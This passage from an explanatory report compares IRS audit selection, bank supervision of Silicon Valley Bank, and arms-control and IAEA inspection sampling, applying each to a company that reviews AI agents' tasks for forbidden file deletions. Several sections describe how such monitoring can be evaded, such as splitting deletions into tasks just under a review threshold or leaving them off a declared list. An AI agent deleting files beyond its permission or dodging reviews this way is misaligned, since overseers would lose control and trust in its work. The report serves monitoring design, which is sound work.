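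More flexible models predicted errors more accurately but shifted audits further from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Switching the target to dollars moved audits substantially towards high-income taxpayers and raised more revenue. An organisation that improves its model without reconsidering the target may therefore get better at finding cases it cares less about. For the company, a score that predicts any violation would count a $1,000 file deletion and the loss of a $1 million database the same.

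Black and colleagues also tried standard methods for making algorithms fairer, which equalise certain error rates between income groups. These reduced some of the disparities but cost a lot of revenue. Requiring audit rates to rise with income cost only a modest amount. A model that predicted dollar amounts produced roughly the same rise in audit rates without that requirement. Even this model probably underestimates evasion by the rich, because random audits miss some of it.

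Audit costs can reverse the ranking again. At the average costs in the previous section, a mail audit of the $1,000 case would cost $564 and return $1.60 per dollar spent, while an in-person audit of the $32,000 case would cost $6,418 and return $1.25. When Black and colleagues selected audits purely for return on cost, nearly all of them fell on lower-income people. This calculation omits how audits affect later tax payments. The previous section gave evidence that some mail audits reduce those payments, which suggests that the calculation overstates the return on cheap audits.

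### Racial disparities and unanswered letters

The IRS uses a separate system, the Dependent Database, to select most audits of refundable credits such as the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the incomes of low-paid workers. The system checks, for example, whether government records support a claim that a child lives with the taxpayer. It scores the returns it flags, and the IRS audits them from the highest score down until it has filled its workload.

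GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) reviews this system in light of a 2023 study by Hadi Elzayn and others at Stanford University and the IRS. The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and his co-authors estimated it from names and locations. They found that Black taxpayers were audited at higher rates than others, and that differences among EITC claimants accounted for 78% of the disparity. Among unmarried claimants with dependents, the audit rate was more than four percentage points higher for Black men than for other men. The IRS's own researchers have confirmed racial disparities in audits.

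One possible cause is how the IRS counted results. It judged how well it selected audits mainly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the return as it was. If a taxpayer never answered the audit letters, the IRS withheld the refund and counted the audit as a change. Between 25% and 36% of audits from the Dependent Database ended without an answer in fiscal years 2017 to 2022, and IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. Because the IRS used past results to plan new audits, GAO warned that the IRS could select people who were unlikely to reply instead of people who had broken the rules.

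A random sample would not fix this problem, because the recorded outcomes are unreliable. The company would have the same problem if its reviewers recorded a violation whenever a contractor failed to answer a question. Its score would then partly predict which contractors are slow to reply.

IRS officials replied that earlier research had not found large numbers of eligible people among those who didn't respond. They also estimated that unanswered audits exaggerate non-compliance by a similar amount for Black taxpayers and others. If that is right, unanswered letters explain less of the disparity than GAO's warning suggests.

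GAO found other weaknesses. Some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. Under the scoring model that the IRS used from 2009 to 2024, a return that broke more rules than another could still get a lower risk score. In 2011, the IRS concluded that one of its outside databases was too unreliable to justify freezing refunds automatically, but it kept using that database to choose people for audit.

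In simulations by Elzayn et al., selecting EITC claimants to keep the no-change rate low tended to lead to higher audit rates for Black claimants, but selecting them to find the most unpaid tax did not.

The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which included calculating the no-change rate excluding unanswered audits. It also replaced the scoring model in 2024. In a pilot, the new model had a lower no-change rate but selected a high share of people who did not adequately respond, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is real.

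The IRS also had not settled what fair selection meant. In GAO's 2015 review, some staff said it was fair to ignore where a taxpayer lived, while others said they needed the location to judge whether expenses were reasonable. The IRS then adopted a definition that includes selecting returns by the likelihood of errors but does not mention race or any other demographic characteristic.

### Staying just below the threshold

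People who know what attracts an audit may change what they report. In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that an unusually large number of firms reported revenue just below that figure, especially in industries where sales leave more of a paper trail. This fits the earlier evidence that enforcement matters most when auditors can verify what they are told, since closer monitoring threatens a firm more when its customers also keep records.

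The company would invite the same behaviour if it reviewed only tasks that delete more than 100 files. A contractor who wanted to delete 150 files without permission could split the job into two tasks of 75. The company might notice a suspicious number of tasks just under the limit, but it would not review any of them. It could remove most of the benefit of splitting by making the chance of review proportional to the number of files. If a task with 150 files had a 10% chance of review, two tasks with 75 files would have a 5% chance each, and the company would have a 9.75% chance of reviewing at least one.

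## Sorting by tier and acting on findings: bank supervision and Silicon Valley Bank

A revenue limit like Spain's €6 million sorts firms into two tiers, and a firm's tier determines how closely the authority watches it. US bank supervisors similarly sort banks into tiers by size. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on supervisors moving banks to a higher tier as their risks grow and acting on what examiners find. Supervisors did both too late at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that served technology start-ups and failed in March 2023.

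### How tiered supervision works

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, describes its tiers in its own review of the failure, which Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led in 2023. A regional bank has assets of $10 billion to $100 billion, and a large bank has more. (Smaller banks and the eight most important ones have their own tiers.)

A bank's tier determines how many examiners supervise it and how strict its rules are. A lead examiner and a few colleagues supervise a regional bank, and others join them for particular examinations. A large bank has a bigger, dedicated team, which monitors it all year and also examines it alongside similar banks, using the same questions for each. Large banks face stricter rules on capital, which absorbs losses, and on liquidity, which is the ability to pay out cash on demand.

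When examiners want a bank to correct something, they issue a finding, called a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". They also rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall rating. Newell (2023) explains in *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* that a poor rating can stop a bank from opening branches, entering new businesses or merging. If problems continue, supervisors can move to a memorandum of understanding, a private agreement to fix them, and then to public orders and fines.

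*Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), reports that examiners spent 7,919 hours on SVB in 2019, when it was a regional bank, and 24,719 in 2022, when it was a large one. SVB was also in worse shape by 2022, so its tier does not explain the whole difference, but the figures allow a rough estimate of the time that tiers save. At those rates, supervising ten regional banks and one large bank would take about 104,000 hours a year. Treating all eleven as large banks would take 272,000. Dividing the 104,000 hours equally would give each bank about 9,400, so the large bank, whose failure would do the most damage, would lose more than 60% of its supervision hours.

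### From growth to failure

At the end of 2017, SVB had assets of about $50 billion, then the Fed's threshold for large-bank supervision, and SVB's examiners had started to discuss moving it to that tier. In 2018, Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks, and in July the Fed raised the threshold to $100 billion, so SVB remained a regional bank.

In 2020 and 2021, venture capital poured into start-ups, which deposited much of it at SVB. The bank's assets grew from $113 billion at the end of 2020 to $209 billion a year later. SVB put a large part of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. By the end of 2022, about 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

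SVB formally became a large bank in 2021. The Barr review dates the move to February, when the bank crossed the threshold, and the OIG dates it to June, when its four-quarter average did. The regional examiners finished their ratings in May, giving the bank a 2 overall and a 1, the top rating, for liquidity. The new team started a liquidity examination in August and issued six findings on 2 November, two of them urgent. It considered lowering the ratings but put off the decision.

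In 2022, interest rates rose from 0.25% in March to 4.5% in December. SVB expected them to fall again and removed its hedges, the contracts that protected it against rising rates. In May, examiners issued urgent findings about its board, risk management and internal audit. In August, they lowered its overall rating to 3 and its liquidity rating to 2. In November, they found its model of interest-rate risk unreliable and planned to lower its market-risk rating from 2 to 3 early the next year.

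The bank's unrealised bond losses grew from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion at the end of 2022, more than its capital of $15.5 billion. These losses would become real if SVB had to sell the bonds to repay depositors. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after, when California's bank regulator closed the bank. Examiners had still not issued the lower market-risk rating. SVB had 31 open findings, which, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*, was about three times as many as its peers.

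### A tier that lagged behind the bank

Averaging assets over four quarters keeps one unusual quarter from changing a bank's tier. But the average lags furthest behind when a bank is growing fast, which is when closer supervision matters most. When the average reaches the threshold, the current assets of a bank growing steadily by 5% a year are about 2% over it, while those of a bank doubling every year are 27% over. SVB had about $161 billion when it officially became a large bank in June 2021, 61% more than the threshold.

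Staffing took even longer. The San Francisco Fed, which supervised SVB, asked for 12 more examiners in March 2021 but did not have a complete team until August 2022, when the bank had $211 billion in assets. Some of this delay was deliberate, because supervisors did not want to appear to impose large-bank standards on a bank that was still legally exempt from them.

Meanwhile, examiners in the regional tier spent less time on SVB as it grew, with hours falling from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020. Even this was more than the hours recommended under BETR (Bank Exams Tailored to Risk), a model used to rate a bank's activities by risk and estimate how long to spend on each. For 2019, the recommended total was 4,870 hours, of which 3,920 were for credit risk and only 50 for liquidity. One interviewee called the recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff". Officials told the OIG that the Fed had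 developed BETR for banks with less than $10 billion in assets and had never tested it on regional banks, because there were too few of them. The IRS, by contrast, uses random audits to keep its risk score calibrated, as the previous section described.

The Fed also misjudged SVB in a second risk ranking. When the pandemic began, it paused on-site work at regional banks and gave priority to those that lent to hotels, restaurants and other vulnerable businesses. The Fed classed SVB as low risk because SVB's customers were in technology, and cancelled five examinations in a year when the bank grew by more than half.

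### A risk in plain view

Examiners had much of the information they needed. In March 2019, they wrote that SVB's deposits came mainly from venture capital and private equity firms, which could withdraw them at short notice. They issued a finding on liquidity management but still rated liquidity 1 because the bank had plenty of cash. According to the OIG, both supervisors and managers seem to have assumed that depositors would stay out of loyalty.

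In June 2022, Fed surveillance staff, who monitor data on all banks, listed SVB among the banks with the highest unrealised losses. They warned that such banks might have to sell bonds at a loss if depositors withdrew their money. The examination team did not change its priorities. In its August letter, it described the bank's large holdings of cash and bonds as protection against the risks of rapid growth, although most of those bonds were losing value. The team did propose an in-depth review of interest-rate risk, but it put problems with governance and internal audit first. It eventually scheduled the review for May 2023, but the bank failed that March.

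People interviewed by the OIG said that regional examiners concentrated on a bank's financial results, while large-bank examiners concentrated on how it managed risk. SVB's examiners therefore relied on its results when it was profitable but poorly managed. They were studying its management by the time its finances deteriorated.

### Findings that led to no timely action

Supervisors also failed to act on problems that they had recognised and written down.

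| Weakness | Recorded | Planned response | Position when SVB failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | February 2021 | Memorandum of understanding and lower management rating | Supervisors had chosen to monitor the problem instead |
| Liquidity planning | November 2021 | Lower ratings | Liquidity still rated "satisfactory", all six findings open |
| Board and risk management | May 2022 | Memorandum of understanding | Still a draft |
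| Interest-rate model | November 2022 | Lower market-risk rating | Not issued |

Twelve of the 31 open findings required "immediate" attention. The oldest of these, on fixing weaknesses in computer security, had been open for two years and nine months.

The new team put off lowering the ratings in 2021 partly because the regional team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. It wanted more evidence before contradicting its colleagues, so an outdated rating delayed action on a newer and better examination. The memorandum of understanding was slow because several offices had to agree on it and waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything.

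The finance professor Amit Seru describes the incentives behind such delays in *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Bank Supervision* (2026), an Arabic-language newspaper column. An examiner who acts and turns out to be wrong faces criticism from politicians and the bank. If he waits, the problem may go away, or it may surface so much later that nobody can hold him responsible.

Delay also weakens deterrence. The threshold calculated earlier applies only if violators are penalized once an auditor finds the violation. SVB's managers had little to fear from findings, because their bonuses did not meaningfully depend on how well they managed risk, and the Fed did not restrict the bank's activities until September 2022.

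### What random examinations could have caught

Random examinations could have helped most with the outdated tier. If the Fed had randomly picked one in ten regional banks each year for a liquidity examination by large-bank staff, it would have had a 27% chance of picking SVB at least once between 2018 and 2020. Such an examination would probably have found problems, since the large-bank team found six weaknesses the first time it examined SVB, just after the regional team had given the bank's liquidity the top rating.

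However, a rule to examine every bank that grows by more than half in a year would have picked SVB for certain in 2020. Random draws are more useful for finding risky banks that no such rule anticipates, and for estimating how many banks are in the wrong tier. (How many reviews to reserve for this is a question for a later section.)

More examinations would have helped less with the interest-rate risk. Surveillance staff had already found the losses in data that covered every bank, so the Fed did not need a sample to find them. Extra examiners with the same habits could have underrated the danger in the same way. It might have helped to have a second team rate a random sample of banks without seeing the first team's ratings, so that it could not defer to them. Comparing the two sets of ratings would have shown how often examiners disagree.

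Random examinations could not have addressed the failure to act, and they would have added to a list of findings that was already too long.

### Light rules or misdirected attention?

In his cover letter to the Federal Reserve (2023) review, Barr calls the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" by the bank, and other accounts also place primary blame on the bank's managers. The accounts differ on why supervisors did not make the managers change course.

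The Barr review puts much of the blame on the policies of 2018 and 2019. The higher threshold delayed large-bank supervision of SVB by at least three years, and the bank faced lower capital and liquidity requirements. Staff also said that, under Barr's predecessor Randal Quarles, they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. For example, they dropped the memorandum on information technology because they believed policymakers would not support it.

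The evidence for this pressure comes largely from interviews with staff, who had an interest in blaming their leaders. The review found no formal policy that required the change, and it describes the effect on SVB as hard to judge. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, which summarizes the review, also says that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure.

The OIG accepts that the new threshold mattered but focuses more on how supervisors did their work, criticising the use of BETR, the late handover between teams and the neglect of interest rates. It also found that the San Francisco Fed had met every requirement for how often to examine the bank. The San Francisco Fed carried out more than 40 examinations and ratings assessments between 2018 and 2023. Counting examinations would therefore not have revealed that supervision was failing.

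Newell, a bank lawyer and former Fed employee, argues that supervisors were "plenty assertive", but about the wrong things. The list of open findings partly supports him, since at least 13 of the 31 were about computer systems and data security, while seven were about liquidity or interest rates. He adds that supervisors knew SVB was breaking liquidity and risk-management standards that already applied to it, but did not enforce them. If so, lighter rules cannot be the whole explanation. Newell was a fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, though he testified in a personal capacity.

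In September 2026, the Fed released preliminary findings from a second review, by the consulting firm Starling. They support part of Newell's argument. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that staff knew or should have known about the bank's main vulnerabilities by March 2022. Starling blamed the delay partly on a longstanding "culture of risk aversion" and on confusion about who could make decisions. It said the 2018 changes and Quarles's directives had not caused the delay.

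The Fed has not published the full report, so outsiders cannot check this. Democratic senators had already objected to the choice of firm, writing in a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Starling appeared to be deeply connected to Quarles. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the findings appeared to "rewrite history".

The competing explanations fit different periods. Until the middle of 2021, the higher threshold kept SVB away from the examiners who were most likely to find its weaknesses, and Starling's conclusion about later delays does not contradict this. But by March 2022, SVB had been a large bank for at least nine months, so its tier can't explain why supervisors were so slow to deal with interest-rate risk. The delay was expensive, because at the end of 2021 SVB could still have sold all its bonds for a loss of about $1.6 billion, a tenth of its capital.

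### The Fed's changes in 2025 and 2026

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, has overhauled supervision on the view that examiners were looking at the wrong things. Under principles released that November, examiners should concentrate on material financial risks instead of "processes, procedures and documentation", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed releases new principles for bank supervision* (2025). The law firm Simpson Thacher's *Fed issues new principles to significantly shift bank supervisory priorities* (2025) describes tighter limits on issuing findings and the return of non-binding "observations" for lesser matters. Under the principles, examiners also should not give management disproportionate weight in a bank's ratings.

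The Fed then began to review its open findings to turn those that were not material into observations, according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026). In April 2026, it replaced the principles with an expanded version. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the new version favours the banks on balance, in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). After the Starling findings, the Fed introduced monthly reports that take unresolved concerns directly to senior officials. Seru writes that it also plans to have fewer committees and five regional heads of supervision, which could speed up decisions.

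The argument for these changes is that a long list of findings makes the few that matter easy to miss. In an October speech reported in The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, Bowman said that none of the 54 findings issued to SVB since 2019 addressed its core financial risks. That seems to conflict with the Fed's own list, which includes seven findings on liquidity and interest rates. She may have meant that those seven were about plans, limits, tests and models, and did not require the bank to hold fewer long-term bonds or rely less on uninsured deposits.

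But weak processes can be an early sign of financial trouble. SVB's faulty interest-rate model was a problem of process, and examiners concluded that it had given the bank a false sense of safety while rates were rising. The new approach to ratings might also have made it harder for supervisors to take their strongest step, which was lowering SVB's overall rating to 3 in August 2022. Management was rated 3 and every other component was rated 2, so examiners who had to give management less weight might have left the overall rating at 2.

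Tighter limits on findings could also make examiners more cautious, and both reviews found that examiners had already waited too long for certainty. Reclassifying findings as observations shortens the list even if the banks fix nothing, so a shorter list will not prove that supervision has improved.

### Triggers and deadlines

An organisation that uses tiers should set triggers that move a case up because of its growth as well as its size, and should prepare the move before the case reaches the threshold. One official told the OIG that large-bank experts should get involved when a growing bank reaches $75 billion, a level that SVB passed in 2020. After the OIG's report, the Fed promised guidance on how to move banks between tiers and how quickly to form a new team. A growth trigger will sometimes send experts to a healthy bank, but that does much less harm than leaving a bank like SVB in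 the wrong tier for a year.

Each finding needs an owner, a deadline and a consequence for missing the deadline. For example, a bank's liquidity rating could fall automatically if it had not fixed a serious liquidity weakness within six months, unless a named official gave written reasons for waiting. For SVB's findings of November 2021, that deadline would have been May 2022, when interest rates had only begun to rise. A lower rating might not have made the bank change its investments, but someone would have had to decide whether to go further. Seru similarly proposes that AI tools flag risks that have become materially worse and that examiners who choose to wait be required to explain why. The Fed's monthly reports are useful because they show delays to senior officials, but they do not by themselves require anyone to make a decision.

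Deadlines may lead examiners to close findings too early or avoid issuing them. The organisation can check for early closure by re-examining a random sample of closed findings.

The company with the AI agents would need similar rules. If it sorts tasks into tiers by the agents' permissions, it should re-sort them whenever an agent gains a permission or a type of task suddenly becomes more common, rather than wait for an annual review. It also has to match its reviews to how many violations it can fix. Its targeted reviews catch 12.5 violations a week. If its engineers can fix only ten a week, the backlog will reach 130 after a year, and the company would do better to move some reviewers to fixing the violations already found.

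## Choosing where to inspect under a quota: arms control

Arms-control inspectors usually can't send more people when they are worried, as a bank supervisor can, because the country they inspect has agreed to only a fixed number of visits. The country may also have had months to hide what they are looking for. Inspectors get the most out of their visits by making the country declare what it has before they choose where to look.

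### Why states limit inspections

Cost is one reason to limit the number of inspections. New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, replaced the 1991 START treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), both countries wanted inspections that cost less and interfered less with their armed forces. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* lists a simpler and cheaper system among the treaty's goals.

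The savings from cutting monitoring can be small compared with what is lost. Under START, American inspectors permanently watched the gates of a Russian missile factory at Votkinsk, but New START dropped this monitoring. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, calls the decision penny wise and pound foolish, since in 1991 the US Defense Department put the cost of such monitoring, including a Russian post in Utah, at $12.4 million a year. Smith had analysed New START as a Senate staff member and helped make the case against it.

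Secrecy is another reason, because inspectors who come to count weapons may learn how they work. Under New START, the host could cover each warhead on a missile so inspectors could count the warheads without studying them. The *Protocol on Inspection* of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) lets escorts keep inspectors out of any room whose only entrances are personnel doors no more than two metres wide. The inspectors lose little by this, since they are looking for tanks, artillery and aircraft.

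Inspections are also reciprocal. A state that demands 50 inspections a year has to let foreign officers inspect its own bases about 50 times. In New START's first 11 months, the United States inspected Russian facilities 16 times and Russia inspected American ones 17 times.

### Quotas in Europe

NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed the CFE treaty in 1990 to limit their non-nuclear forces between the Atlantic and the Urals. Russia left it in 2023 and NATO members then suspended it, but its rules are still a good example of a carefully designed quota. Each state declares its "objects of verification", mostly brigades, regiments, air wings, depots and airfields, and must accept a number of inspections equal to a percentage of these objects. This number is called its passive quota.

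| Period | Inspections, as a share of declared objects | Most that can be challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 15% of inspections |
| Each of the next three years | 10% | 15% of inspections |
| Next 120 days | 20% | 15% of inspections |
| Every later year | 15% | 23% of inspections |

The quota is highest when there is a new declaration to check, first of what each state has and later of what it has left after its cuts. It is lower during the three years of cuts because inspectors can watch states destroy or convert equipment without using any quota.

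A state cannot refuse an inspection of a declared site, but it can refuse a challenge inspection, which may cover an area of up to 65 square kilometres almost anywhere else. If it refuses, it must give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contains no limited weapons. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, a US government commentary, explains that a refused request does not count against the challenge quota, and that inspectors can use unused challenge inspections to visit declared sites. A state with 100 declared objects would eventually have to accept 15 inspections a year, of which at most three could be challenge inspections.

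Inspectors give at least 36 hours' notice of their arrival but do not name the first site until they are in the country. To be safe, a cheating state would therefore have to clean up every site where it was cheating each time inspectors announced a visit.

The rules also limit inspectors' freedom to choose targets. No state can use more than half of another's quota in a year. If a quarter of the declared objects in Germany are American, no more than a quarter of the declared-site inspections there can be of American forces. According to the commentary, the last limit was meant to stop a country such as the Soviet Union from using all its inspections in Germany on the Americans. A risk score that flagged mostly American units would therefore have been of limited use.

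### Eighteen visits a year

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and up to eight were Type Two, at places such as storage depots, repair facilities and test ranges. The inspecting side gave 32 hours' notice and named the site after its team had landed. On a Type One visit, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads.

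The number of inspections per facility rose slightly, from 0.47 a year under START to 0.53, because Russia had fewer places to inspect, about 34 compared with 60. A Type One inspection also combined two tasks that START had counted separately, checking the weapons at a base and counting the warheads on a missile. Critics still saw the new total as a cut because START had allowed 28 comparable inspections.

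### How declarations multiply a small quota

An inspection is much more informative when inspectors can compare what they find with a declared list. If a country has declared 10 tanks at a base and inspectors find 12, they have caught a false declaration. Without a declaration, they would have learned only that the base has 12 tanks.

The Congressional Research Service explains that START inspections were meant to confirm information from satellites and data exchanges, not to count the weapons independently. Under New START, both countries listed a serial number for every missile and heavy bomber. An inspector who found a missile whose number was not on the list for that base would have evidence of a violation without counting the rest of the force.

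The chance of finding at least one false declaration depends on how many there are. Suppose that inspectors visit k of N declared sites, chosen at random, and that d of the declarations are false. The first false one escapes with probability (N − k)/N. If it does, the second escapes with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. With 15 visits among 100 sites and three false declarations, the chance that all three escape is

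85/100 × 84/99 × 83/98 = 61%

The inspectors therefore have a 39% chance of catching at least one. The table gives the chance for other cases, assuming they never visit the same site twice and always recognise a false declaration.

| False declarations | 15 visits, 100 sites | 20 visits, 100 sites | 18 visits, 34 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | 53% |
| 3 | 39% | 49% | 91% |
| 5 | 56% | 68% | 98% |
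| 10 | 82% | 90% | Over 99% |

The last column uses New START's numbers but treats its two types of inspection as interchangeable, so it is only a rough guide. Cheating that has to go on for years is also easier to catch. Three false declarations that have a 39% chance of discovery each year have an 86% chance over four years, provided that the inspectors draw new sites each year. (They also have to avoid using up the year's quota too early, for the reasons given in the earlier section on audit rates.)

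The company with the AI agents could require similar declarations. Suppose one contractor is responsible for 1,000 of the week's tasks, and 20 of these contain forbidden deletions, out of 50 violations that week overall. The company asks him to list every file his agents deleted, and he leaves out the deletions from those 20 tasks. If the company reviews ten of his tasks at random, it has an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 20. Such a finding would show that his list is false, which is a good reason to review his other 990 tasks, whereas without a list it might look like an isolated mistake. Reviewing the rest after any such discovery raises the average catch from 0.2 violations a week to 3.7, but a full follow-up takes almost the entire weekly budget of 1,000 reviews.

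None of this helps with sites that are missing from the list, and inspecting areas at random is very unlikely to find them. Germany has room for about 5,500 areas of 65 square kilometres, so three random challenge inspections would cover about 0.05% of the country. Inspectors need satellite pictures or other intelligence to decide where to go. Declarations still help, because a tank in an undeclared place is suspicious in itself.

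### What ten missiles can show

Smith objects that New START's inspections could never verify its main limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The inspections covered ten missiles a year, only 2–3% of the force. Whether one of those missiles carried more warheads than Russia had declared or all ten declarations were correct, inspectors still could not tell whether the total exceeded 1,550.

He is right that the sample could not establish the total, but it could still have been good at catching large-scale cheating. Suppose Russia had 400 missiles and wanted to exceed the limit by 10%, or 155 warheads. If it put one extra warhead on each of 155 missiles, ten random inspections would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If it put three extra on each of 52 missiles, the chance would still be about 76%. These chances apply only if inspectors could pick any missile in the country.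 They had to pick a base first, so Russia would have done better to put all the extra warheads at one or two bases and hope that nobody went there.

Finding a single mismatch would also have to have consequences. Smith suggests that the United States tell Russia it will treat any mismatch between a declaration and an inspection as a violation of the overall limit. Each missile inspection would then test the whole declaration, which is how declarations are supposed to work, but clerical errors would also cause diplomatic crises.

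Smith would rather go back to START's counting rules. START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, however many a particular missile carried. Each side could count missiles mostly by satellite and multiply, so it relied much less on sampling. The disadvantage is that the total no longer measures how many warheads are deployed. The company could make the same trade by limiting how many agents have permission to delete files and checking every agent's permissions, instead of sampling tasks to count deleted files.

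Smith's more serious complaint is that New START allowed both sides to keep spare warheads and missiles that could carry more warheads than they did. Either side could therefore prepare to exceed the limit quickly in a crisis, and no inspection could have found a violation because the treaty permitted these preparations.

### Sampling a nuclear inventory

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody has diverted material to make weapons. A plant gives the inspectors a list of its items, and they measure a random sample. They calculate the sample size with the finite-list formula from the section on rare failures, n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)), where N is the number of items and β is the risk the agency accepts of missing a diversion.

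The IAEA chooses d, the number of falsified items, by asking how much missing material would matter. For plutonium it uses 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Take a store with 200 cans, each supposed to contain 2 kilograms. Someone who wants 8 kilograms has to empty at least four, so d is 4. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can, inspectors need to measure

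200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 87.5, or 88 cans

A 50% chance requires 32 cans, and a 20% chance requires 11. These samples are very large compared with the company's 1%, because there are only four cans to find.

The diverter could instead take half of the plutonium from each of eight cans. With more falsified cans, a sample of 51 is enough for a 90% chance of including one, but the inspectors need an instrument that can tell a half-empty can from a full one. He could also take 40 grams from every can. The inspectors could then detect the theft from any can, but only with a measurement accurate enough to notice that 2% is missing. IAEA inspectors therefore measure many items quickly and a few precisely. The company's reviewers could similarly skim many tasks for obvious violations and study a few closely for subtle ones.

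Inspectors who sample a plant's inventory learn little about material that passes through between visits. At some fuel factories, the IAEA covers this material with short-notice random inspections. The operator regularly sends declarations of what has arrived and left to an electronic "mailbox", where he cannot change them, and keeps the material on site for an agreed time in case inspectors come. He therefore has to commit to his declarations before he knows which shipments will be on site when inspectors come. If he keeps each shipment for a week and inspectors make six visits a year at random times, any given shipment has about an 11% chance of being on site during a visit.

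### Treating states differently

Until the 1990s, the IAEA decided how much to inspect mainly by the type and amount of nuclear material declared at each plant, so countries with large nuclear industries, such as Japan and Canada, took up much of its effort. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. Checking the declared material more thoroughly would not have revealed it.

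The IAEA has since moved towards evaluating each state as a whole. It works out how the state could plausibly obtain material for a weapon, including in undeclared plants, and plans inspections to cover those routes. It considers factors such as the state's technical abilities, its cooperation, and the agency's past experience with it. If the agency concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can usually inspect the declared plants less often.

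Russia and several other countries objected that this would treat states unequally. They feared that officials would rely on subjective judgements, or on intelligence from governments with their own motives, and inspect political opponents more heavily. The IAEA replied that it considers the same objective factors for every state.

Applying the same factors to every state does not fully answer the objection, since someone still has to judge how cooperative each state has been. But the old rules were also unequal, because they put the heaviest burden on the countries with the most declared material, whether or not anyone suspected them. IRS staff faced a similar disagreement about whether fairness required them to ignore where a taxpayer lived. The IAEA's approach is easier to defend if the agency records its reasons for each state and keeps some unpredictable inspections everywhere, so that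 its evaluations do not depend entirely on its earlier opinions.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allows much stronger challenge inspections than the CFE treaty. Any member can request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and must explain the suspicion. The organisation's Executive Council then has 12 hours to block the inspection as frivolous or abusive by a three-quarters majority.

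The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, though inspectors can check vehicles leaving it in the meantime. This gives the state about five days to clean up, which may be enough to remove documents but perhaps not every chemical trace.

Once the inspectors are inside, the state can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". It can cover equipment, switch off computers, and limit chemical tests to checking whether particular substances are present. It can also ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. If they choose five out of 20 at random and only one contains anything illegal, they have a 25% chance of picking that building. A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way.

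No challenge inspection has ever taken place, although the OPCW regularly practises for one. The deterrent effect of these inspections can't fully explain why, because the United States has publicly accused Russia of keeping a chemical weapons programme and has not requested an inspection. In 2021, after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 countries used a milder procedure to send Russia formal questions.

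A request is also politically risky because it amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser might have to reveal how it got its information. The accused state could respond with a request of its own.

Fear of a false alarm seems an even better explanation. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a site is illegal, and that an inspection of an illegal site has a 40% chance of finding proof. Inspectors will then find no proof 72% of the time. After such a result, the government should still put the chance that the site is illegal at 58%, but the accused state would announce that inspectors had cleared it. A government that expects this may prefer to stay suspicious and keep watching rather than request an inspection.

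We can't tell from the lack of requests how much cheating the threat has prevented, but the threat must become harder to believe after almost three decades without an inspection. The CFE treaty is better in that a request need not be an accusation, because every state with territory in the treaty's area is supposed to accept at least one challenge inspection a year. An organisation whose managers hesitate to order a special review of a colleague's work could similarly set aside a few such reviews each month and always use them.

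### After the inspectors left

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The two countries stopped exchanging data on their forces that year. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

Without inspections, each side had to trust the other's declared warhead numbers, and without declarations it had to estimate them. Each side can still use satellites to count silos, submarines and bombers, but satellite images don't normally show how many warheads are on a missile. The two sides also lost the regular contact that inspections provided. The Congressional Research Service notes that START inspections had eased suspicion by giving officers from both countries this contact and a better understanding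 of each other's forces.

In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Russia still opposed intrusive inspections. President Trump had said in July that the treaty was not an agreement "you want expiring". When it expired, he called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension.

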